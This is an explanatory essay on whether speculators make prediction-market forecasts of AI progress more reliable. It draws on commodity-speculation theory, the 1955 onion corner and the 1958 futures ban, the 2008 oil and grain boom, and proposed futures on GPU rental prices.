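# Do speculators make AI forecasts more reliable? Prediction markets compared with commodity markets

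## What speculators do, and what a contract on AI progress pays

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. The standard type, called an event contract, pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. When such a contract trades at 60 cents, traders and journalists commonly read the price as a 60% chance that the event will happen. Modern prediction markets date to 1988, when the University of Iowa opened a small real-money market on elections and economic outcomes, according to *From corn prices to football games* (2026), published in the University of Nebraska newsletter Cornhusker Economics. People can now also trade on artificial intelligence, such as which company will have the top-ranked model next month or when a laboratory will release its next system.

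The prices depend on speculators, people who trade to profit from a price they think is wrong and have no other stake in what is traded. Economists have long argued about how speculators affect the price of corn or oil. Milton Friedman argued that a speculator who makes money must be buying low and selling high, which steadies the price. Critics reply that speculators also distort it. In a contract on AI, no good changes hands and outsiders get only a forecast from the market, so the question here is whether speculators make that forecast more reliable.

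Speculators make AI forecasts more reliable if their trading brings the price closer to the true probability of the outcome the contract pays on. That outcome must also be a fair measure of AI capability, because a good forecast of a poor measure is of little use. Even if both conditions hold, asking people for their estimates might produce the same forecast.

Four platforms come up often. Kalshi is an American exchange, under federal commodities regulation, where customers trade event contracts for real money. Polymarket also uses real money and settles its trades on a blockchain. On Manifold, people trade with play money. Metaculus has no trading. Forecasters enter probabilities, and the site combines and scores them.

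People can forecast the same subject with or without trading. Humanity's Last Exam is a test for AI models with 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. In Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, users traded on ten score ranges for the best result by the end of 2025. In Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), forecasters predict the top score on the same exam a year later, but the site has no trading.

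### Four people at one order book

A corn grower does not know in spring what price the harvest will bring. The grower can remove that risk by selling a futures contract, an agreement that fixes today the price of a good at a later date. Someone who trades to reduce a risk their business already carries is a hedger. A speculator takes the other side and hopes to profit. Cornhusker Economics points out that the typical buyer of a contract on Saturday's football game had no risk to begin with and creates one by buying.

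Now take a contract that pays if Company A's model tops a public leaderboard at the end of the month. Its order book lists the prices at which people are willing to buy and sell. If the highest bid for Yes is 58 cents and the lowest offer is 62, both may come from a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell and earns the gap between the two prices. Market makers generally have no view on whether the price should rise or fall, as Kalshi explains to its customers.

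A fan of Company A pays 62 cents for the contract because a small bet makes the leaderboard more fun to watch. The fan is a noise trader, someone whose trades carry no information about the outcome. A software firm that expects to lose business if Company A pulls ahead is a hedger, and pays 62 cents for the contract as a kind of insurance. A third buyer has spent a week comparing the leading models and puts the chance at 70%, so paying 62 cents gives them an expected profit of 8 cents. This buyer is a speculator, and also an informed trader if 70% is closer to the truth than the price is.

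The market maker cannot tell these three apart. It earns 4 cents by buying from one noise trader at 58 and selling to another at 62. If it sells an informed trader a contract at 62 that is worth 70, it loses 8 cents on average, which cancels the profit from two such round trips. Market makers who fear informed traders therefore set a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. A wider gap means less liquidity, which is how much people can trade without moving the price far. The economist Albert Kyle built a well-known model in 1985 around a market maker in this position.

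*Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) introduces noise traders as agents whose existence economists had hypothesized. Their existence is more plausible on a site where people bet for fun. It is doubtful, though, that contracts on AI attract hedgers. Cornhusker Economics lists what an event contract needs before a business can hedge with it: enough liquidity, objective settlement, and a payoff closely related to the firm's actual losses. A leaderboard rank on one morning is only loosely related to anyone's losses, so most contracts on AI results are more like bets on a football game than corn futures.

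### Writing, trading and settling the contract

An event contract is created when two people disagree. In Polymarket's example, one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No. The exchange converts the combined dollar into one Yes share and one No share, and each buyer gets one. Before fees, one side's gain is the other's loss. Either buyer can sell before the result is known. A Yes buyer who paid 60 cents can sell at 75 after a promising product launch and keep the 15 cents even if the event never happens.

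The displayed price may not be one at which anyone can trade. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, so a best bid of 34 cents and a best offer of 40 cents appear as 37%. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead. In a market with few traders, the probability that a newspaper quotes may therefore come from a single old trade.

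A contract's written terms determine what its price forecasts, and they are more specific than its title suggests. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract pays $1 if a named model is first on the LMArena leaderboard (now Arena) at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on a given date. LMArena asks users to vote between pairs of answers and turns the votes into a rating for each model, the Arena score. The contract uses a ranking that allows for the margin of error in those scores, so two models can share first place. If they do, the higher Arena score wins, then the larger number of votes, then the earlier release date. Kalshi's *TOPAI* contract uses the same leaderboard but names a company, and pays if that company has the top model on any day in the period. A tie pays nothing under *TOPAI*, so when two companies share first place, *TOPMODEL* can pay $1 while *TOPAI* does not.

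Other contracts have terms less closely tied to AI capability. Kalshi's *IMOAI* contract, on AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, pays if somebody wins either of two named prizes. A model that solved every olympiad problem outside those competitions would not trigger it. Under Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* terms, the AI company itself is the source that decides the outcome. Access for only some paying members counts as a release, but a closed beta does not. The outcome of Robinhood's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* depends on whether the adjustment for answer style is switched on or off on the leaderboard's web page.

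Resolution is the decision, under these rules, on whether the event occurred. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond. Kalshi decides the outcome itself and can open a review. Even a carefully worded contract can lead to a dispute, so its price partly reflects how traders expect it to be resolved. At the Super Bowl in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced during the halftime show, but viewers could not tell whether she was singing. Traders had staked more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market on who would perform. Kalshi found the case ambiguous and settled at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 for No, as Fortune (2026) reported. Polymarket settled its own contract on the same dance differently.

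### Reading 60 cents as 60%

The price of a contract that pays $1 if an event occurs is usually read as the probability of that event. A buyer at 60 cents gains 40 cents if the event occurs and loses 60 if it does not, and so breaks even on average when the chance is 60%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy Yes, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to buy No, which pushes it down. The price settles where the two sides balance.

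Charles Manski (2005) showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that the market price need not equal traders' average belief. Suppose traders care only about expected profit, so each bets a whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. At a price of 60 cents, every dollar in the market consists of 60 cents from a Yes buyer and 40 cents from a No buyer. So 60% of the money must belong to people who think the chance is above 60%, but we can't tell from the price how far above. In symbols, the price π solves π = P(q > π), where q is a trader's belief and traders are weighted by budget.

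Very different groups of traders can meet that condition. If 40% of the money belongs to people who are sure the event will not happen, and the rest to people who put the probability just above 60%, the average belief is about 36%. If 60% of the money belongs to people who are certain the event will happen, and the rest to people who put the probability just under 60%, the average is about 84%. In general, at a price of π, the average can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π².

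Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that hardly anyone bets everything on a small edge. They assumed traders have logarithmic utility, meaning each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q buys y(q − π)/[π(1 − π)] contracts at price π. With $1,000 and a belief of 70%, that is about 417 contracts at 60 cents, or a quarter of the trader's money; with a belief of 65%, it is half as many. Because demand rises linearly with belief, purchases and sales balance when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other ordinary attitudes to risk, the price differs from that average, typically by less than a percentage point when beliefs span ten points.

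Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tested their theory on data from the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush traded at 55 cents, while polls found that about 62% of the public thought Bush the likelier winner. They worked out which spreads of opinion could produce both numbers, and the average belief was between 54% and 59% under every assumption they tried. This was an easy test, because their theory predicts the smallest gaps between price and average belief when prices are near 50 cents. It also used the public's beliefs in place of the traders'. An American football contest in which some 1,300 contestants per game stated their probabilities directly is better evidence. Market prices stayed close to the contestants' average, though a little further from 50%.

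In the final version of his paper, Manski accepts the result for logarithmic utility but maintains that price depends jointly on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz concede that prices near zero or one dollar are less trustworthy when opinions differ widely. Contracts on unlikely AI outcomes often trade at such prices. By Manski's formula, a price of 5 cents is consistent with an average belief anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%. That range is narrow in percentage points but spans a fortyfold difference in odds.

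The dispute may not matter, though, to anyone who wants a forecast. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's paper "something of a red herring" because the claim for prediction markets was always that the price predicts well, whether or not it matches what the average trader believes. That claim can only be tested against outcomes.

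### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of all events priced at 70% should occur. A forecaster can meet this standard without being informative. Suppose ten out of twenty events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which events are more likely. Another gives ten of the events an 80% chance, and eight of them happen, then gives the other ten a 20% chance, and two of them happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated and far more useful.

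The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the more useful one averages 0.16. Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by forecasting 70%, and 0.30 by forecasting 100%.

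Published scores can't always be compared directly, because two versions are in use. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) add the squared gaps for Yes and No, which turns 0.09 into 0.18.

Market prices can do very well on this kind of scoring. The football contest used a version of the Brier score. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that in 2003, two mock entries that copied prices from prediction markets finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000. One of the two markets used play money.

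### Why some mispricing has to remain

Gathering the information that makes a price accurate takes time and money. Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that a price therefore cannot keep reflecting all information. If it did, anyone could learn that information from the price for free, and nobody would pay to gather it. But if nobody gathered it, the price would reflect none of it, and a trader could profit by gathering some.

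In their model, a trader can pay a fixed cost to learn part of what an asset will return. Traders who pay buy when the news is good, which raises the price. The others can infer some of the news from the price, but not all of it, because the price also moves for unrelated reasons. As more traders pay, the price becomes more informative and the advantage of paying shrinks, until it just covers the cost. The remaining mispricing compensates traders for the cost of the information. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) applies the same reasoning to Polymarket.

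Cheaper or better information makes the price more informative, but more noise does not make it less informative. Noise raises the reward for being informed, and in the example that Grossman and Stiglitz solve, just enough extra traders pay for research to cancel out the added noise. They proved this only under particular assumptions about risk and chance. Still, noise traders, such as people betting for fun, are useful because their losses pay for the research.

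The profit available in a market can be too small to pay for the research that would correct the price. Suppose $500 of research would show that a contract trading at 60 cents is worth 70. Each contract bought at 60 cents then has an expected profit of 10 cents, so a trader would have to buy 5,000 of them, for $3,000, to recover the cost of the research. If only 2,000 are available at that price, the expected profit is $200 before paying for the research, so nobody does it and the price stays at 60 cents.

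In a real order book, the trader would gain less per contract because the price rises as they buy. If it rose evenly from 60 to 70 cents, the average gain would be 5 cents and the trader would need 10,000 contracts. The trader must also pay for the research before knowing what it will show, and it may show that 60 cents was the right price.

A trader can forecast better than the market and still lose money. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi, cite a test in which AI systems traded on their own forecasts. Several forecast better than the market, and all of those lost money. Fees, thin order books and the size of the bets are each part of the reason. An agent that followed Gu and colleagues' betting rule made money in a month's trial on Kalshi. A trader with a worse forecast than the market's can also make money. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, the true chance is 60%, and a trader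 believes it is 90%. The trader's forecast is further from the truth than the market's, but each contract bought at 50 cents earns 10 cents on average. The buying also moves the price toward the true chance until the price reaches 60 cents.

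## Commodity speculation tested: onions in 1958, oil and grain in 2008

In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that profitable speculators stabilize currency prices. He reasoned that speculators who destabilize a price must, on average, sell low and buy high, and so lose money. As the blog The Market Monetarist summarizes the argument in *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3*, these speculators soon have to find another job, so stabilizing speculators come to outnumber them.

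### How storage steadies a price

Suppose this year's large corn harvest sells at $4 a bushel, and next year's poor one would sell at $8. A trading firm buys a million bushels this year, stores them and sells them next year. If each million bushels moves the price by $1, corn now costs $5 this year and $7 next year. The firm earns $2 a bushel before storage costs, and people eat a little less corn this year and a little more next year, when it is scarce. Other firms will copy the trade until the gap between the two prices just covers the cost of storage. The trade can move corn from this year to next, but not the reverse.

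Speculators can also raise today's price of corn without storing any themselves. If they expect a poor harvest and bid next year's futures contract up to $7 while corn still costs $4, a grain elevator can buy corn today, sell the futures contract and store the corn until delivery. Its profit is certain if storage costs less than $3, and its buying raises today's price. Futures trading therefore affects the price of actual corn by changing how much people store.

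A little algebra shows when Friedman's argument holds. Let d be how far the price would stand from its average on a given date without speculators, s the amount speculators buy on that date (negative if they sell), and b the price change that each unit causes. With speculators, the price stands d + bs from its average. If they eventually sell everything they buy, their profit is Π = −Σs(d + bs), and the squared distances from the average add up to

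Σd² − 2bΠ − b²Σs².

If speculators make any profit, this total is smaller than Σd², the total without speculators. In the corn example, it falls from 8 to 2. Speculators who lose a little money also steady the price, because of the last term.

The proof assumes that b is the same on every date, so that a purchase always moves the price as much as a sale of the same size. It also assumes that d does not depend on what speculators did earlier. Each of the best-known counterexamples drops one of these assumptions.

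Storage should also link one year's price to the next, and commodity prices are strongly correlated from year to year. *Competitive Storage and Commodity Price Dynamics* (Deaton and Laroque, 1996) showed that the evidence does not fit the explanation economists often gave, that speculators cause this correlation, although storage can smooth prices as the theory describes.

### Rational speculators who unsettle prices

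Hart and Kreps (1986), in *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, assumed that speculators are rational, compete with one another and all have the same information. These speculators buy when the price is likely to rise, which is not necessarily when it is low. In their example, 100 new units of a good reach the market each period. Consumers usually pay $10 a unit, but in one period out of a hundred, an event such as a war or a famine makes them willing to pay $1,000. A warning always appears one period earlier, but nine out of ten warnings are false.

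When a warning appears, speculators buy 50 units at $10, of which 30 survive storage. One time in ten, they sell those 30 at $1,000 each, which covers the cost of all ten purchases several times over. The other nine times, the warning is false and they sell to consumers who already have 100 fresh units, which lowers the price to $9 unless a new warning has appeared. Without speculators, the price is always $10 or $1,000. With them, it is also $9 about 8% of the time, and the peaks are no lower. This market violates the assumption that b is constant, because selling after a false alarm moves the price but buying at $10 or selling at $1,000 does not.

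Hart and Kreps admit that they "cooked" the example to make it stark, and they conclude only that speculation may destabilize prices. But they think the example resembles real markets, where rumors of great changes are far more common than the changes themselves.

The example looks different if the purpose of the price is to forecast. An event contract that pays $1 if demand is huge in the next period should trade at zero when there is no warning and at 10 cents when there is one. Its price would jump at every warning and fall back nine times out of ten, but it would still be the best forecast anyone could make. Its Brier score would be 0.0090, better than the 0.0099 for a price that stayed at 1 cent.

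Volatility is therefore a poor guide to the quality of an event contract's price. If the price always equals the event's probability given what is known, the squared price changes from a starting price p until resolution add up, on average, to p(1 − p). For a contract that starts at 60 cents, that average is 0.24, whether the news arrives all at once or in a hundred small pieces. Price movement is a sign of noise only if it exceeds that amount on average over many contracts.

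In the other counterexample, speculators make the price wrong, which is more worrying for a forecast. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) assumes noise traders who follow trends, buying after a rise and selling after a fall. Their demand depends on earlier price changes, which speculators can cause. So d depends on what speculators did before, and Friedman's argument fails.

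Suppose speculators learn early that a share is worth $10 more than its price. Trend followers buy one share for every $3 that the price has risen, and everyone else sells one share for every dollar by which the price exceeds the share's value. Speculators bid the price up by $15, which is $5 too high. Trend followers then want five shares and the others sell them five, so the price stays there until the share pays out. Without speculators, the price would have stayed the same until the news became public and then risen by $10, too late for trend followers to buy before the payout.

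*Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) adds more trading dates and another piece of information to this model. In the extended version, rational speculation can be stabilizing or destabilizing, and some overreaction may even be a sign that the price is incorporating information efficiently. Whether the result of De Long and colleagues holds therefore depends on who knows what and when.

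Speculators can also do harm if there are too few of them. *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, by Banerjee, Jagannathan and Wang, models a market with two large sellers and one speculator who can store the commodity. By placing orders strategically, the speculator lowers the price while buying and raises it while selling, even though supply and demand are certain.

Stein (1987), in *Informational Externalities and Welfare-Reducing Speculation*, showed that new speculators can make the price less informative to existing traders, even when everyone is rational. This can happen when the newcomers trade on imperfect information of their own. Existing traders who used to infer one clear piece of news from the price can no longer separate it from the newcomers' guesses. Adding speculators would then make the forecast worse. Stein also objects to treating steady prices as the goal, since they need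 not make anyone better off. In Hart and Kreps's example, consumers gain from unstable prices because they sometimes pay $9.

### The onion corner of 1955

Between 1884 and 1953, members of the US Congress introduced at least 330 bills to limit or ban futures trading, according to a count cited in *Populists v. Theorists* (Jacks, 2007). Critics sometimes disagreed about the harm. In the 1890s a national farmers' association condemned wheat futures for lowering the price of wheat, and three weeks later a millers' association condemned them for raising it. Onions were the first commodity whose futures Congress banned.

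Onions harvested in late summer in the northern states keep for up to seven months. Any left in March compete with the new crop from Texas, and nobody stores onions for another year. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had offered onion futures since 1942. Anyone who sold a contract had to buy it back before it expired or deliver onions in Chicago. A trader who owned nearly all the onions in Chicago and had also bought futures could therefore charge the sellers almost any price, a scheme known as a corner.

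Vincent Kosuga, a New York onion grower, and Sam Siegel, a Chicago produce distributor, bought 928 carloads of onions in the autumn of 1955. The Commodity Exchange Authority, the federal regulator, charged that this was 98% of the stock available for delivery in Chicago, Time reported in July 1956. The two men then threatened to flood the market unless 13 growers bought onions from them. The growers paid $168,000 for 285 carloads, and in return Kosuga and Siegel promised to keep their own onions off the market until March.

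The regulator charged that they then changed sides. By February they had sold futures on 1,148 carloads, so they would profit if the price fell. They shipped aging onions out of Chicago, had them sorted and repacked, and shipped them back so that traders would think new supplies were arriving. A 50-pound bag that had cost $2.75 in August cost $1.02 in February and 10 cents by mid-March.

One buyer did not finish paying for 50 carloads of onions, and the dispute reached the US Supreme Court, which ruled for Kosuga in *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959). Another of the growers, Veril Baldwin of Michigan, was president of the National Onion Association (*Financial History*, 2021), which put him in a good position to seek a remedy.

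The regulator's report *Futures Trading in Onions* (1956) recommended limits on how much a speculator could hold, and these took effect that September. Congress went further in August 1958 and banned onion futures, with a fine of up to $5,000 for violations. The Senate agriculture committee blamed speculation in futures for "severe and unwarranted fluctuations" in onion prices. However, most speculators don't have the warehouse full of onions and the shortage of competitors that Kosuga and Siegel had relied on.

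### Onion prices with and without futures

The ban gave economists a rare chance to compare prices for the same crop with and without futures trading. Onions had traded without futures in the 1930s, with them from the mid-1940s, and without them again after 1958. Holbrook Working in 1960 and Roger Gray in 1963 concluded that futures had reduced seasonal swings in onion prices, which typically rise between the harvest and the spring as storage costs accumulate. Gray found smaller swings during the storage season in the futures years than before or after them, according to Knowledge Problem's *Onions, Oil, Speculators, Congress*. He had only a few seasons of prices from after the ban.

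Aaron Johnson's *Effects of Futures Trading on Price Performance in the Cash Onion Market* (USDA, 1973) used weekly and monthly prices from 1930 to 1968, excluding the Second World War. It extended the two earlier analyses and found that the flatter seasonal pattern lasted through the nine crop years after the ban, except in 1958 itself. If futures trading had caused the flatter pattern, it should have disappeared after the ban.

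Johnson also assessed price discovery, the process by which trading brings new information into the price, by measuring how widely prices ranged within each month. The range narrowed substantially between the 1930s and the futures years, and it did not widen significantly after the ban. Much of the narrowing came from one unusual crop year, 1931. When he excluded 1931 and 1958, he found no significant change in how onion prices behaved over the whole period. Jesse (1973), in a shorter article for the same department, likewise reported no difference between the periods before, during and after futures trading.

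Dropping inconvenient years can be abused, but Johnson had reasons for dropping these two, because 1931 was unlike any other year in the data and 1958 fell between the periods with and without futures trading. Still, an effect that depends on one harvest in the 1930s is weak evidence for futures. Justin Fox pointed out in Time in 2008 that onion prices were the least volatile on record in the 1960s, when there was no futures trading. Better weather, transport or onions may have been responsible.

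Jacks later examined monthly Chicago prices from 1953 to 1963 and, contrary to Johnson, found that prices were calmer with futures, even though his futures years include the collapse of 1956. Two of his three measures, the average month-to-month change and a test for a shift in the seasonal pattern, support this clearly. The third, the standard deviation divided by the mean, supports it only weakly. Jacks attributes that to a rise in the average price from $1.30 a bag to nearly $2.50 after the ban, which lowers the ratio for those years.

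The onion evidence is still disputed because each harvest provides only one season of prices. Onion futures traded for about a dozen harvests after the war, and weather, transport and military purchases changed along with the law. Studies that use different years and measures can therefore reach different conclusions.

Berlin offers a cleaner comparison because Germany banned grain futures from January 1897 and allowed them again in April 1900. Using daily data, Jacks found that wheat prices in Berlin were more volatile during the ban than before or after it. In Liverpool and New York, volatility fell when Berlin's futures market closed and rose when it reopened, so a general change in the wheat trade is an unlikely cause. But the German law also stopped the exchange from publishing its prices for futures and for immediate sale. Some of the extra volatility may have come from farmers and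 millers losing a public price they could consult, and other ways of publishing an estimate might have prevented that part.

Jacks also compared prices before and after the launch of futures in 16 commodities, and seasonal swings shrank in all 16. Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of futures from that of other improvements in trade over the same years. The United States banned options on commodities in 1936 but Britain did not, so Hoellmann and Iorgulescu (2024) used London as a control for Chicago. They found that grain futures in Chicago became more volatile soon after the ban but less volatile in the long term. Options are a different instrument from futures, but the result suggests that the first few years after a ban can be a poor guide to its overall effect.

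Most of this evidence favors futures markets or finds no effect, and little of it suggests that ordinary speculation made crop prices swing more. It is less informative about forecasts, because a stable price in October can still be a bad prediction of the price in March.

### Index funds and the boom of 2008

Oil rose from about $50 a barrel in January 2007 to $147 in July 2008, then fell below $40 by the end of the year. Corn, wheat and rice prices also rose sharply and then fell. In May 2008 the hedge fund manager Michael Masters, testifying to a US Senate committee, blamed the rise on a new kind of buyer, the commodity index fund. These funds gave pension funds and other investors a share in a basket of commodities by buying futures and replacing them with later ones before delivery. Masters estimated that the money invested this way had grown from $13 billion at the end of 2003 to $260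 billion in March 2008.

Masters called these investors "index speculators", but an index fund buys regardless of whether oil is underpriced. That makes it closer to a noise trader than to a speculator, so the dispute over 2008 was largely about how a large amount of uninformed buying affects a market.

His most memorable comparison was between China's yearly oil consumption, which had risen by 920 million barrels in five years, and index investors' holdings of oil futures, which had risen by 848 million. But unlike China, a fund that buys a futures contract and sells it before delivery uses no oil. Futures also don't run out, because an exchange can create a new contract whenever a buyer and a seller agree, as it can with event contracts. Still, heavy buying can move a price if the sellers are cautious, so data were needed to test whether index investors had raised prices.

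The agricultural economists Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders tested whether changes in index funds' positions helped to predict later price changes. In *The Impact of Index and Swap Funds on Commodity Futures Markets* (2010), written for the OECD, they found no sign that the funds had caused a bubble or increased volatility. They considered this evidence strongest for crops and livestock, where the US regulator published fairly accurate figures on the funds' positions, and weaker for energy. In *Devil or Angel?* (2009), written with Robert Merrin, they had also pointed to markets that did not fit Masters's account. Prices soared for some commodities that index funds hardly invested in, such as rice, but there was no comparable boom in cattle and hogs, where the funds held a large share of contracts.

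Kenneth Singleton reached a different result for oil in *Investor Flows and the 2008 Boom/Bust in Oil Prices* (2014). When index investors' positions had grown over the previous 13 weeks, oil futures tended to keep rising. However, the weekly positions were estimates inferred from the funds' holdings in agricultural markets, and Irwin and Sanders objected that such estimates could be badly wrong for oil. James Hamilton and Jing Cynthia Wu, in *Effects of Index-Fund Investing on Commodity Futures Prices* (2015), found a similar pattern in oil for the same years, but it did not predict prices afterwards, so it may have been a coincidence of one boom and bust.

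In *Index Investment and the Financialization of Commodities* (2012), Ke Tang and Wei Xiong found that from about 2004 the prices of crops and metals became more closely correlated with the price of oil. The change was larger for commodities in the two most popular indices than for those outside them. Growth in China would have affected both groups, so it does not easily explain the difference. The result suggests that a commodity's price can pick up movements that have little to do with its own supply and demand, which makes the price a noisier forecast. It does not show that index funds raised the level of prices.

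The most direct test of whether speculation raised oil prices used inventories. If speculation pushes oil futures above what supply and demand justify, the price of a barrel today rises only if someone holds oil back to sell later. Inventories should therefore grow if speculation is raising the price, but not if the world is simply using more oil. Lutz Kilian and Daniel Murphy built this difference into a statistical model of the oil market in *The Role of Inventories and Speculative Trading in the Global Market for Crude Oil* (2014). Their model attributes the price rise from 2003 to 2008 to growing world demand. It finds a role for speculative demand in earlier episodes, including 1979 and 1990, so the method can detect speculation that shows up in inventories.

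Kilian and Murphy had figures only for oil above ground. A producer who expects higher prices can also speculate by leaving oil in the ground, which would look like a shortage of supply. If drivers and factories hardly reduce their use when prices rise, a small amount of hoarding could also raise the price a lot. Kilian and Murphy answer that oil use responds to price more than earlier estimates implied. The test gives a similar result for grain, since stocks were low in 2007 and 2008, when hoarding should have made them high.

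In *Informational Frictions and Commodity Markets* (2015), Michael Sockin and Wei Xiong question the test's assumption that firms buy less of a commodity when its price rises. In their model, each manufacturer sees only a small part of the world economy and uses commodity prices to judge the rest. A higher copper price makes production more expensive, but it is also a sign that other manufacturers are busy and that customers will buy more. If the second effect is strong enough, manufacturers buy more copper when its price rises.

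If investors push up copper futures for reasons unrelated to the economy, manufacturers may mistake the rise for a sign of economic growth and order more copper. Their orders raise the price of physical copper without inventories having to build up. Sockin and Xiong suggest that something like this may have happened in early 2008, when oil prices kept rising even though rich economies were already slowing. They model how it could have happened but do not measure how much it contributed.

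On the evidence so far, demand explains most of the boom, and Masters's claim that index funds were the main cause is probably wrong. Index funds could still plausibly have had a smaller effect on prices, especially on how prices moved together.

### Which harms need a physical good

The onion scheme, the 2008 dispute and the models involve four ways trading can do harm, two of which depend on owning the commodity.

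| Channel of harm | How it works in a commodity market | Does it need a physical good? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | Traders keep goods off the market, which raises today's price | Yes |
| Corner at delivery | One trader owns the deliverable supply, and those who sold futures must pay that trader's price | Yes |
| Feedback buying | Speculators buy ahead of trend followers and push the price past the asset's value | No |
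| False signals to producers | Firms mistake noise in the price for news about demand and change their orders | Only for the effect on orders |

A trader can't corner a contract on which AI model will rank first on a leaderboard, because the losing side owes a dollar rather than a physical good that someone could hoard. A futures contract on computing power would be closer to the commodity case. Some event contracts have a related weakness, in that a trader may be able to influence the outcome.

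Feedback buying needs only traders who buy because the price has gone up, and a site that shows price charts to people betting for fun may well attract them. A fixed payout date does not rule it out, since the asset in De Long and colleagues' model also pays out on a known date. A close payout date does help, because a speculator who sells an overpriced contract on next week's leaderboard waits only a week to be paid. The most they can lose is a dollar a contract, less what they received for it.

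False price signals can also occur in prediction markets, though they mislead different people. A company planning a data center might treat a jump in the price of an AI contract as news when a few people betting for fun caused it. In Sockin and Xiong's model of commodity markets, manufacturers who misread a price this way order more of the commodity, which pushes up its price and seems to confirm the mistake. Building a data center does not require buying the event contract, so this feedback is missing unless the company or its imitators also trade. The false price can still mislead people until traders correct it or the contract resolves, which takes years for some AI contracts.

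## Futures on AI computing power compared with contracts on AI results

The exchange that traded onion futures until 1958 now belongs to CME Group, which also runs markets in corn and crude oil. In May 2026, CME Group and the data company Silicon Data announced futures on computing power, or compute, and in August they set the launch for 5 October. Companies that train or run AI models often rent chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) by the hour. One contract would track the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip, and the other that of the newer B200.

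Apart from their subject, futures on AI computing power resemble futures on oil or corn. Comparing them with event contracts on AI results helps show which differences between prediction markets and commodity markets come from the type of contract and which come from the subject.

### A month's rent for one chip

Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month of continuous use of one chip, according to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). Traders would quote the price in dollars per GPU-hour, so a one-cent change would be worth $7.30 per contract. They could trade contracts for each of the next 36 months. The contracts settle in cash against Silicon Data's index, so nobody delivers any chips.

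CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* explains that the index measures hourly on-demand rents at neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. The index excludes hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. On-demand customers make no long-term commitment, so the index also leaves out the long-term deals that large AI companies negotiate privately.

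Suppose an AI developer must rent 100,000 GPU-hours in March, and the March futures price is $2.50 per GPU-hour. The developer buys 137 contracts, which cover 100,010 GPU-hours. If the rent rises by 50 cents, the developer pays $50,000 more for its chips and gains $50,005 on its futures. A 50-cent fall would reverse both effects, so either way its March computing costs about $250,000. CME's exchange fees for a non-member would be about $940, or just under a cent per GPU-hour.

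A data center operator has the opposite problem, since it earns the rents that developers pay. It could sell futures to lock in its revenue, as Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*. The operator's lenders also lose if rents collapse, so they might sell futures too.

The hedge works only if the index moves with the rent the developer pays. If the developer's supplier charges 70 cents more while the index rises by 50 cents, the developer is still about $20,000 worse off. Such gaps are likely because rents vary by chip, location and contract terms.

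### Delay at the regulator

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and event contracts in the United States, asked for public comment before deciding on futures for computing power. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market in which most of the money moves through private agreements and a few large providers may have considerable power over prices. The CFTC asked whether any existing index of rental prices for computing power was reliable enough to settle a futures contract.

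One of its worries was that providers could move the index themselves, because some indices use the rates that providers post. If one provider's rate makes up 10% of an index, raising that rate by $1 while the contract settles lifts the index by 10 cents. A provider that also holds 10,000 futures contracts would gain $730,000, though it might lose customers in the meantime.

Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, answered that Silicon Data's indices are hard to manipulate because they use data from many neoclouds, and called the delay a mistake. Kutler (2026) reported in *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* that DRW and CME's venture arm have both invested in Silicon Data. Wilson also co-founded Compute Exchange, a marketplace that supplies some of the data. He may still be right, but these interests are a reason to want outside checks on the indices.

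CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned why the review was taking so long when Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). The October launch did not go ahead. The CFTC received more than 100 responses to its request (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). It extended its review of the two CME contracts to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). In mid-November, CME's website still described the futures as pending regulatory review, and neither CME nor the CFTC appears to have announced a decision since.

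Other exchanges have similar plans. Intercontinental Exchange wants to use an index from Ornn, and Nodal Exchange wants to use one from Compute Desk. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes Compute Desk's plan. If several of these markets open, people will have several prices for compute to choose from.

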